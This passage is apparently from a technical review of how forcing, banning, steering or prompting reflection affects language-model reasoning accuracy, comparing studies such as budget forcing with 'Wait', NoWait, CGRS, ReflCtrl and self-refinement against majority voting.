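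Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, appended "Wait" many more times, using three models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 1,100. It then fell with more repetitions, to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and question sets.

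In one of their examples, the model changes a right answer to a wrong one when forced to think longer. A man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The model correctly gives his profit as $70,000, and gives the same answer after about 5,000 tokens of forced thinking. After about 12,000 tokens, it answers that he lost $10,000.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers lie along a line in a bell curve with standard deviation a. The reward is another bell curve, of width b, and the distance between the two centres is d. The average reward is then

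1/√(2π(a² + b²)) × exp(−d² / (2(a² + b²))).

With d = 2 and b = 1, the average reward is 0.054 if the model always gives the same answer (a = 0). It rises to 0.121 at a = 1.7, because some answers land near the best one, and falls to 0.088 at a = 3.9, because many land far from it on either side. The centre of the answers stays fixed throughout. If the centre is already at the best answer (d = 0), any extra spread lowers the reward.

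Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They conclude that the early gains in accuracy are an illusion produced by randomness.

The growing spread could plausibly explain the fall in accuracy, but it doesn't explain the rise well. The smallest model started with 82.2% of GSM8K questions right and 17.8% wrong. To gain 5.1 points, it had to fix at least 29% of its wrong answers, or 38% if even 2% of its right answers became wrong. The answers are numbers, so a random change would rarely produce the right one and would usually make a right answer wrong. Something more selective must have happened, such as real correction or a change in how often the scoring software could read the answer. Entropy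 rose during both the gain and the loss, so its rise doesn't show which process was at work.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested voting among separate attempts, using the same total number of tokens. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, voting raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal attempt, while repeated "Wait" lowered it by 11.8. Forced thinking is clearly a bad use of that many tokens. The case against using "Wait" once or twice is weaker, because the forced model did best at 1,100 tokens, which would allow fewer than three separate attempts, leaving little to vote on.

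### Other words and a learned token

If "Wait" works by making a model reflect, a better signal to reflect might work better. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) trained such a signal in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*. They added one new token to the vocabularies of the three models that Ghosal and colleagues used, and appended it wherever budget forcing would append "Wait". A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The new token's embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait", and RL then adjusted it by rewarding correct and properly formatted answers. The rest of the model stayed fixed, so the model couldn't learn any new mathematics.

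They compared the learned token with ordinary words and with an explicit instruction, "Critique your previous step and try again". The table shows accuracy when the software could stop the model from ending its trace up to three times. GSM8K here means GSM8K-Platinum.

| Model and questions | No forcing | Instruction to critique | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1% | 76.1% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
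| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 88.9% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 77.8% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 79.6% | 80.3% | 86.2% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.1% | 24.5% | 23.9% | 24.1% |

These sets have far more questions than the AIME, and the researchers sampled several answers to each, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains. "Wait" helps on the easier questions. It had less opportunity to help on the AIME because traces were often very long, and the word was never added if a trace reached the limit of 9,216 tokens before the model tried to stop.

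"Hmm" did about as well as "Wait", although it is hardly an instruction to check anything. The instruction to critique, the most explicit request for reflection, had little or no effect. This doesn't show that doubt is useless, because an order in the middle of a model's own trace is unlike most of its training text, and the model may have continued it poorly.

The learned token seems to have prompted reflection more effectively. The words that most often followed it began a check or a reconsideration. In one trace, the model calculates a farmer's weekly income from eggs as $7,938, continues after the token with "no, let me try that again", and gets the right answer, $294.

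Ringel and colleagues also report how often the smallest model's answers differed with and without the token. On GSM8K, 7% of comparisons went from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. Given the model's starting accuracy, the fix rate was about 32% of initially wrong answers and the break rate about 3% of initially right ones. Random spreading would not produce this contrast, at least with only a few forced continuations.

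The learned token also led to longer traces than the ordinary words did. Ringel and colleagues argue that length doesn't fully explain the higher accuracy, because answers with the token were more accurate even among traces of similar length. But the token itself affects trace length, so comparing traces of similar length doesn't hold question difficulty fixed. For example, a 2,000-token trace without forcing may come from a hard question, while one with the token may come from an easy question with an extra check.

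The scoring method affected the results as much as the choice of word. When software accepted only answers in the required format, "Wait" appeared to lower the smallest model's GSM8K accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9%. When a second model read the answers that the software couldn't, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. The word had made the model follow the format less often, and strict scoring counted these formatting failures as wrong answers. Strict scoring also greatly exaggerated the gains from the learned token, because that token's training had rewarded good formatting.

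### Where forcing gives little or does harm

Budget forcing adds "Wait" even when the model has good reason to stop. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to add "Wait" only when it was needed. When a model was about to stop, they made it produce a provisional answer and measured its certainty as the lowest probability it gave any token in that answer. They let the model stop if its certainty was high and appended "Wait" otherwise. On the 2025 AIME, this left the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model about the same and could lower that of a 70-billion-parameter model.

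This result counts against the idea that models simply stop too early, since one would expect reflection to help most when the model is unsure. A likely reason is that the remaining questions were too hard for the models. Even without forcing, the 14-billion-parameter model found most of its right answers within about 10,000 tokens and gained little after 25,000.

In machine translation, forcing models to think longer lowered quality slightly but consistently. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, inserted a single "wait" when any of eight models was about to end its reasoning trace. The traces grew, often by 100 to 200 tokens, and 55 of 64 quality scores fell, though the 64 are not independent because each translation received several scores. On the 100-point scale used by a judge model, every drop was under one point.

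Li and colleagues interpret a model's stopping as a sign that it has thought enough for the task. Their other results support this, since the same general-purpose models gained almost nothing from thinking for more than about 100 tokens. A translation also has no single right answer to check against, so a model that keeps revising may replace a good wording with a slightly worse one.

Thinking longer may also do little to help with factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested longer thinking in general on 1,000 short factual questions. Of the models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Flash became consistently more accurate, but both it and GPT-5-mini gave more false answers as they thought longer. Rechecking can't supply a date that the model never learned, though it can expose a mistake in a calculation because the model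 can redo the calculation.

### After reinforcement learning with a length limit

In their November 2026 study, Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested whether appending "Wait" could restore a model's ability to benefit from long thinking after training had removed it.

RL usually limits the length of each answer to save computation, and an answer that reaches the limit unfinished gets no reward. The researchers trained three small models on mathematics problems with limits well below the length the models normally needed, then tested them with much higher limits. After training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B was 34.8 points more accurate than the original model on AIME questions at that limit, but 30.2 points less accurate than the original with 64,000 tokens available. All 18 main training runs, across the three models, produced the same reversal.

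When the limit was raised to 64,000 tokens, the trained model still wrote only about 5,000 on average, compared with about 27,000 for the original. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because the training limit has become part of the model's behaviour. This fits R1-Zero's training, in which answers grew longer and more accurate when DeepSeek raised the limit partway through.

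They changed one part of the training at a time to find the cause. Removing the division by answer length, which Liu and colleagues had criticised, made almost no difference. How the training treated unfinished answers mattered much more. In training with an 8,000-token limit, letting the model give a final answer at the limit nearly removed the later loss, but it also nearly removed the gain within the limit.

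Two SFT experiments support the same conclusion. The researchers trained the original model on its own correct traces of up to about 4,000 tokens, then tested it with 64,000 tokens available. Training on traces that had ended naturally raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Training on longer traces that software had cut off at about 4,000 tokens, forcing an answer, lowered accuracy by 38.4 points. Both sets were short and ended in correct answers, so the harm came from learning to stop in the middle of the reasoning.

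If the trained model had only learned to stop too soon, making it continue should have made it more accurate. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed its final answer, blocked the end of its trace and appended "Wait", up to four times. With 64,000 tokens available, this added about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens on average. Accuracy didn't change on the AIME, but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They conclude that the training compressed the model's reasoning rather than just teaching it to stop early.

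The experiment shows that adding "Wait" four times doesn't restore the accuracy the model lost on the AIME. It is weaker evidence that the model could no longer use a long trace, because the model never wrote one. Even with the additions, its traces averaged roughly 7,500 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original model. After each "Wait", the model wrote a little more and then tried to stop again. A stricter test would make it continue until its traces were as long as the original's, though Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that it might then start to lose correct answers.

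### Separating the word from the extra thinking

In all these experiments, any real difference in accuracy was an effect of the intervention. But appending "Wait" simultaneously makes the trace longer, steers what comes next, and implies that something may be wrong. It also acts only where the model would have stopped, so these experiments don't measure the value of checks made earlier in the trace.

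Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of having to continue by blocking the end of the trace without adding a word, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. Like Ringel and colleagues, they also compared "Wait" with other words and found that "Hmm" worked nearly as well. However, "Hmm" and "Alternatively" also suggest a second thought, as do "But" and "However" in Tsui's tests with planted errors. A word such as "Next" or "So" would be a better control for doubt, because it would keep the model writing without implying a mistake.

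Ghosal and colleagues compared forced thinking with fresh attempts by the same model using the same number of tokens, and the fresh attempts did much better at large budgets. Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1-32B with a vote among up to 64 answers, but those answers came from the model before fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of forced thinking from that of fine-tuning.

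None of these studies controlled for both length and doubt by having a model continue for the same number of tokens after "Wait" and after a neutral word. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the exact length of the trace in one experiment, but they always used "Wait" to reach it. If it included both right and wrong first answers, the matched comparison would show whether implied doubt changes the fix rate, the break rate or both. It would not show whether the model had actually checked anything, since Wu found that a model can respond to "Wait" by writing that it will recheck and then copying out its previous solution.

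## Suppressing or strengthening reflection during generation

If reflection makes answers more accurate, removing it should make them less accurate. Researchers can remove some of it while a model writes by banning the words that introduce checks or by altering the model's internal activity. Unlike appending "Wait", these methods affect the whole trace, including the checks before the first candidate answer.

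### Banning reflective words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, introduced NoWait, a ban on 17 words that often accompany reflection. They drew the words from 32 runs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME. The words include "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "verify", as well as everyday words such as "but", "now" and "any". For each model, they banned every token that contained one of these words, except accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

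Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. NoWait lowers the scores of the banned tokens so far that the model almost never picks them. The model then has to continue with another word, which may or may not make it skip the check.

Wang and colleagues report in their summary that the largest reduction in trace length ranged from 27% to 51% across model families, with accuracy about unchanged. On mathematics, the traces of three large reasoning models shrank less, by 13% to 31%. The table shows accuracy without and with the ban, with the change in length in brackets.

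| Model | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% to 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% to 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% to 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% to 96.0% (−29%) | 70.0% to 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% to 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% to 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% to 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% to 64.4% (−14%) |

The AIME changes are small enough to be due to chance. With five runs on 30 questions, 2 points is three answers out of 150. The AMC gains are larger, but they may come partly from the scoring, which counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens unfinished as wrong. Shorter traces reach that limit less often.

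Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy much more than removing reflection words. When a prompt was meant to make QwQ-32B skip its reasoning, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell to 46.7%, although that test also had a lower token limit.

In models that read images, the ban lowered accuracy in all eight combinations of model and question set. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost between 1.8 and 7.3 percentage points, with traces 40% to 60% shorter. In the worst case, its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%, which is about a fifth fewer right answers. QvQ-72B-Preview lost between 0.1 and 4.0 points, with traces 21% to 30% shorter. The largest reductions in trace length therefore came with losses in accuracy, and the claim that accuracy is unchanged fits the mathematics results better than the image results.

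The ban also hurt three smaller Qwen3 models more. These models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, had learned by imitating stronger models' traces. They lost more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained by imitation depend on the wording of the traces they copied, and that models trained with RL depend less on wording. Size could also matter, since Qwen3-32B is larger than all three. But Phi4-Reasoning-Plus has only 14 billion parameters and lost almost nothing, so size is probably not the whole explanation.

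### Why another study found harm

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information a model's internal activity held about the correct answer at each token of a trace. The estimate jumped at no more than 5% of tokens. The words that the activity favoured at these peaks included "So", "Let", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". The researchers call these words thinking tokens and concluded that they are crucial.

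Banning these words substantially lowered accuracy on mathematics questions, and banning more of them generally lowered it further. Banning the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect.

The two studies banned different words. "Wait" and "Hmm" usually introduce a second thought, but "So", "Let" and "Therefore" introduce ordinary steps of a solution. In QwQ-32B, the most frequent words at the peaks were "To", "the", "we" and "Let". A model that can't write "so" or "the" may do worse for reasons unrelated to reflection. The traces Qian and colleagues analysed also averaged only about 500 tokens, so the peaks probably come from the openings of longer traces, where a model is still setting up the problem.

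The two studies also used different models. Apart from QwQ-32B, the models Qian and colleagues studied had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and Wang and colleagues found such models more sensitive to a ban. The questions are less likely to explain the difference, because both studies used competition mathematics, including the 2024 AIME.

A third experiment suggests that the effect of banning words depends on the type of model, even when the words are mostly reflective. In *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, Huang, Lin and colleagues banned words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces. On the AMC, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 76.7% and its traces shrank by 60%. The drop in accuracy can't be due to losing ordinary connectives such as "so" and "therefore",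 because the model could still use them.

Qian and colleagues' comparison with random tokens is also weaker than it looks, because these models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. If the banned tokens were chosen at random from the whole vocabulary, most would be ones the model wasn't going to use anyway.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) used a stronger comparison in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They took two models trained on R1's traces and banned more than 30 words associated with reflection. In separate runs, they instead banned ordinary words such as "first", "total" and "value", with one set chosen at random and another chosen to match how often the reflective words occurred.

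| Model and questions | No ban | Reflective words | Words of matched frequency | Random ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.4% | 39.0% |

In the cases where banning reflective words lowered accuracy, banning ordinary words lowered it at least as much. The drop in accuracy therefore isn't good evidence that reflection was useful, because banning any common words can disrupt a model's writing.

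The gains are also hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. Under such a tight limit, a ban that shortens responses can raise accuracy just because more of them finish. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 21.6% on the 2024 AIME without a ban. The same model scored 52.2% in Huang and colleagues' tests, where its responses averaged 10,662 tokens.

### How much checking survives

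Banning reflective words doesn't remove all reflection, because a model can still check its work without them. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem and changes its answer from 170 to 350 without using a banned word. Qian and colleagues noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait", with slightly better results, so their ban still allowed some reflective words and the checks they introduce.

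Wang and colleagues compare two of Qwen3-32B's traces on one AMC problem. Without the ban, the model worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The model still discarded a false root and substituted its solution back into both equations when the ban was applied. This is only one example, but it shows how a ban could save many tokens without removing the checks that matter.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each response contained any checking or revision, whatever its wording. When they banned reflective words in the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, almost all the responses that had contained reflection still did. But a response that went from five checks to one would count as unchanged, and the share of individual checks that survive a ban is still unknown.

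Yu and colleagues also prompted the model to use formal language and avoid the listed words. This didn't reliably suppress the words, and in some cases the model wrote "wait" more often than before. Yet on GSM8K, many of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses that had contained reflection no longer did. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points with the instruction and by 1.7 with the ban, so the method that removed more reflection also reduced accuracy more. But the instruction changed the style of the whole response, so the extra loss may have another cause.

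NoWait's results on mathematics show that large reasoning models don't need the usual reflective words, but the models may still need to check their work.

### Suppressing only some of the reflection

If some reflection is useful and some is not, a selective ban should do better than a general one. Huang and colleagues designed Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression (CGRS), which bans reflective words only when the model seems confident. At every blank line in a trace, software has the model produce a provisional answer, without adding it to the trace. It then calculates the certainty

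C = 1 − H / ln V,

where H is the average entropy over the tokens of the provisional answer and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Until the next blank line, the software blocks reflective words at each token with probability

p = max(0, (C − 0.9) / 0.1).

The ban never applies when C is below 0.9, and it applies half the time when C is 0.95. This is a loose standard of confidence. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a C of 0.95 means an average entropy of about 0.6, a little below the 0.69 of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

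The table gives average accuracy over the 2024 AIME, the AMC, MATH and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Normal | With CGRS | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 72.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 75.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 80.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.2% | 79.2% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's traces | 66.8% | 65.2% | 41.9% |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's traces | 61.7% | 64.7% | 18.5% |
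| QwQ-32B | 80.2% | 80.8% | 30.5% |

For Qwen3-8B, this is a better tradeoff than stopping soon after the first candidate answer, which lowered accuracy by 2.9 points for a saving of 24.5% when Kang and colleagues tested it on a partly different set of questions. But the averages don't show some substantial losses. Qwen3-32B fell from 71.4% to 64.0% on GPQA-Diamond, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 91.3% to 87.6% on MATH, making about two fifths more errors.

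One of Huang and colleagues' comparisons nearly holds length fixed. On the AMC, they blocked reflective words at random, at fixed rates, as the 7-billion-parameter model generated answers, instead of blocking them according to the model's certainty.

| Reflective words blocked | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| A quarter of the time | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| Half the time | 80.0% | 3,266 |
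| Always | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| According to certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

Blocking words like "Wait" according to the model's certainty, so that it could still write them while uncertain, gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than blocking them at random half the time. The traces were similar in length, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference, and it seems to matter when the words are available. The difference amounts to ten answers out of 120, from 40 questions and three runs, so the result needs repeating on more questions.

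Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove only reflections that affirm earlier work, which often follow a correct step. They found that the first word of these reflections usually has a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. When a model generated several continuations from the same point, it often continued the solution instead of reflecting.

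They therefore banned "wait" only where the model gave it a probability below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the software blocks a "wait" with a probability of 0.5 and allows one with a probability of 0.8. They tested five models on four sets of mathematics questions. With the best threshold for each model, traces were 8.4% to 18.7% shorter and average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.7 points.

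These thresholds look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose them using results on the same questions. With a single threshold of 0.9 for all five models, each lost 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy. That threshold is hardly selective, since it blocks every "wait" except those the model is almost certain to write.

Even so, the 0.9 threshold reduced accuracy far less than Huang and colleagues' general ban. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AMC accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.8% when low-probability uses of "wait" were blocked, and from 87.5% to 76.7% under the general ban. The general ban also covered "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and it blocked "Wait" even where the model gave it a high probability. Under the threshold, the model lost only some uses of one word and could still begin a check in many other ways.

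Liu, Shen and colleagues also used the selective ban during RL that rewarded short correct answers. One model trained with the ban averaged 63.6% accuracy with 3,595 tokens per answer, while another, trained without the ban but with a stronger reward for brevity, averaged 55.9% with 3,592. At equal length, banning low-probability uses of "wait" therefore reduced accuracy less than strengthening the reward for brevity. But answer length rose and fell irregularly as that reward grew, which suggests that chance in training had a large influence.

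### Steering a model's internal activity

Activation steering, which Tsui used to make a model treat its own errors more like a user's, can also change how often a model reflects. Researchers average the model's internal activity at points where reflection is about to begin, then subtract the average at other points. Shifting the activity in the resulting direction should make reflection more common, and shifting it in the opposite direction should make reflection rarer.

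In *From Emergence to Control*, the researchers recorded activity at the token just before "wait". For comparison, they used the same kinds of token, often full stops, where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. This ensures that the direction doesn't merely separate full stops from other tokens. If v is the direction and h the activity, both of them lists of numbers, they replaced h with

h + α × (h · v) × v.

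Here h · v measures how far the activity already points along the direction, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose v = (1, 0), h = (3, 1) and α = 0.1. Then h · v = 3, and the new activity is (3.3, 1). But if h = (−3, 1), the new activity is (−3.3, 1), which is further from reflection. A positive α therefore amplifies whichever tendency is present, so it doesn't push towards reflection at every token.

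The table shows accuracy without and with strengthened reflection.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Length on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B trained on R1's traces | 84.1% to 87.4% | 29.2% to 33.5% | 14.0% to 18.9% | 2.0 times |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's traces | 92.7% to 93.5% | 55.8% to 58.2% | 27.1% to 34.6% | 2.5 times |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.5% to 36.9% | 0.2% to 6.1% | 5.7% to 6.8% | 1.2 times |
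| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% to 56.8% | 3.9% to 16.1% | 16.2% to 14.8% | 2.1 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0% to 57.7% | 3.5% to 16.5% | 30.9% to 34.1% | 1.8 times |

Strengthening reflection raised mathematics accuracy most in the three models that had not learned from reasoning traces. In the two reasoning models, it raised MATH accuracy by 3.3 and 0.8 points and used at least twice as many tokens. Weakening reflection in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model shortened its MATH traces by 32% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

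The science results need caution because several scores are well below 25%, the score expected from guessing on GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions. Many responses probably contained no answer that the scoring software could read. Steering could therefore have raised some scores by making the model state its answer more often, without improving its reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model also scored only 34.6% with strengthened reflection, lower than the 36.2% that Huang and colleagues measured without steering.

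*ReflCtrl*, from December 2025, found much less benefit from strengthening reflection. It applied the shift only at the start of each reasoning step and averaged results over ten runs. Changes in token count are in brackets.

| Model and questions | Normal | Reflection weakened | Reflection strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 88.3% (−49%) | 90.3% (+124%) |
| Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 95.2% | 95.1% (−43%) | 94.8% (+185%) |
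| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 96.5% | 96.4% (−32%) | 96.4% (+52%) |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 86.0% | 82.1% (−32%) | 86.9% (+50%) |
| Qwen 14B, MATH | 91.4% | 89.2% (−32%) | 91.9% (+75%) |
| QwQ-32B, MATH | 93.1% | 92.7% (−21%) | 93.1% (+33%) |

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. All three models in *ReflCtrl* are reasoning models, and their MATH gains of 0.0 to 0.9 points are similar to the 0.8-point gain of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *From Emergence to Control*. Reflecting more seems to help little when a model already reflects often. Suppressing reflection can still make such a model less accurate, as when Llama 8B's error rate on MATH rose from 14.0% to 17.9%.

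Steering also changes more than reflection. Steps that opened with reflective phrases made up only 23.2% of Llama 8B's tokens on GSM8K, but weakening the direction removed 49% of its tokens. Some of the additional tokens removed may have been work that followed from a check but wasn't labelled as reflection, and some may have been ordinary reasoning.

The direction may also partly represent uncertainty. In *ReflCtrl*, a probe predicted whether an answer was right from the activity along this direction at the end of the trace. It scored 0.85 for Qwen 14B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama 8B's next-token entropy also averaged 0.73 in steps just before reflection, compared with 0.60 in those before other steps. Shifting the activity might therefore change how the model handles uncertainty in general, as well as making it check less.

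Neither table includes a random direction of the same size for comparison, although Tsui's experiment did. This would help show whether the link with reflection matters. The results show that the shift changed accuracy, but another disturbance of the same size might have done the same.

*From Emergence to Control* compares steering with appending "Wait", which gives a rough check on the effect of length. On MATH, appending "Wait" lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy to 40.1% with an average of 3,771 tokens, while steering raised it to 57.7% with an average of 2,887. Extra length alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. But steering could have led the model to write out its first solution more fully, which would also raise accuracy. Distinguishing this from better checking would require grading the first and last candidate answers in the steered traces.

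## Asking a model to review its finished answer

Prompted review takes place after a model has answered a question, unlike word bans and steering, which act while it is still working. In 2023, several groups reported gains from such reviews. Self-Refine has the model alternate between criticising its answer and rewriting it. Reflexion has the model write notes on a failed attempt before it tries again. RCI, which also asks a model to criticise and improve its answer, raised accuracy by about 7% on GSM8K and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

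### When the correct answer decides when to stop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that RCI and Reflexion had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing. Software compared each answer with the correct one, and the model reviewed only the wrong ones. The researchers repeated the experiments with this rule, then had the models review every answer.

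| Model and questions | First answer | Up to two reviews, wrong answers only | Two reviews of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If the model reviews only its wrong answers, the break rate is zero and accuracy can only rise, so even guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that tried two of the remaining four whenever GPT-3.5 was wrong would fix half the errors. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as much as the reviews did.

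GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by almost half when it reviewed every answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find faults pushes it towards one of them. The accuracy of Llama-2, an older open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two reviews.

The evidence of harm is weaker for the strongest model tested. GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.5% on GSM8K before review and 90.0% to 91.0% after two reviews, depending on which of three wordings the request used. It answered only 200 questions, so the loss is one to three answers and could be due to chance.

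Some earlier gains had a source other than the review itself. If the request for a review explains the task better than the original prompt did, the explanation may improve the second answer. On a writing task with set requirements, reviewing with Self-Refine's prompts raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and review lowered it to 75.1.

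### Reviews without hints

Repeatedly asking a model to review its answer can itself suggest that the answer is wrong. To avoid this, *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) used a single round of review. GPT-3.5 answered each question four times independently and wrote a critique of each answer. It then read all four answers and critiques and gave a final answer. In a control condition, it read the four answers without critiques.

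On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, critiques raised a score for similarity to the reference answers from 60.7 to 72.8, compared with 66.8 for a single ordinary answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, critiques lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 76.2%. The control input was of the same kind but had no critiques, so the critiques probably caused both changes, although they also made the input longer.

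Li and colleagues then grouped the HotpotQA questions by how many of the model's initial answers were right. To vary that number more widely, they gave the model ten answers per question and made some of them wrong by having it answer slightly altered questions. Critiques helped when few of the ten answers were right and did harm when most were. The turning point came when about 20% of the answers were right for questions people had rated easy, 30% for medium and 50% for hard.

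Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of fix and break rates, since there are few wrong answers to fix when most are already right. The later turning point for hard questions is more informative because it doesn't follow from that arithmetic.

The researchers also found a likely mechanism. The model usually gave the most common of the ten answers when it had no critiques, but did so less often when it had them. This helps when the most common answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. The researchers suggest reviewing an answer only when repeated answers disagree, which is similar to using entropy to decide when to ask for a second attempt.

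### Review against majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the most common of several separate answers. It is the usual baseline for comparing methods that use the same number of tokens. With enough attempts, if a model is right in 40% of them and no single wrong answer occurs in more than 15%, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. But if one wrong answer occurs in 45%, voting will almost certainly choose it. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays.

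Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared seven methods with majority voting at equal cost. The models were ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH. Two methods, a plain chain of thought and a version that plans first, involve no review. In a third, three copies of the model debate and then vote. The other four were:

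- Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and rewriting
- Reflexion, which retries only if the model judges its answer wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion that always retries three times
- best-of-eight, in which the model answers eight times and then picks the answer it thinks is best.

Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including critiques and debate. For each method, he estimated how accurate voting would be with the same average number of tokens by interpolating between votes of different sizes. For example, if three attempts use 900 tokens and four use 1,200, his estimate for 1,050 tokens would be halfway between the accuracy of voting with three attempts and with four.

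He ran all seven methods on the two smaller models and four of them on the largest, for a total of 36 comparisons with voting. No method was reliably better than voting. Methods were reliably worse in ten comparisons after a correction for testing several methods on each model and question set, but in only two after a correction for all 36 comparisons. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-eight did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

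| Method | GSM8K | Voting at equal cost | MATH | Voting at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 88.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Self-Refine | 88.7% | 92.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Forced Reflexion | 87.3% | 92.9% | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Best-of-eight | 90.7% | 93.2% | 71.3% | 73.7% |

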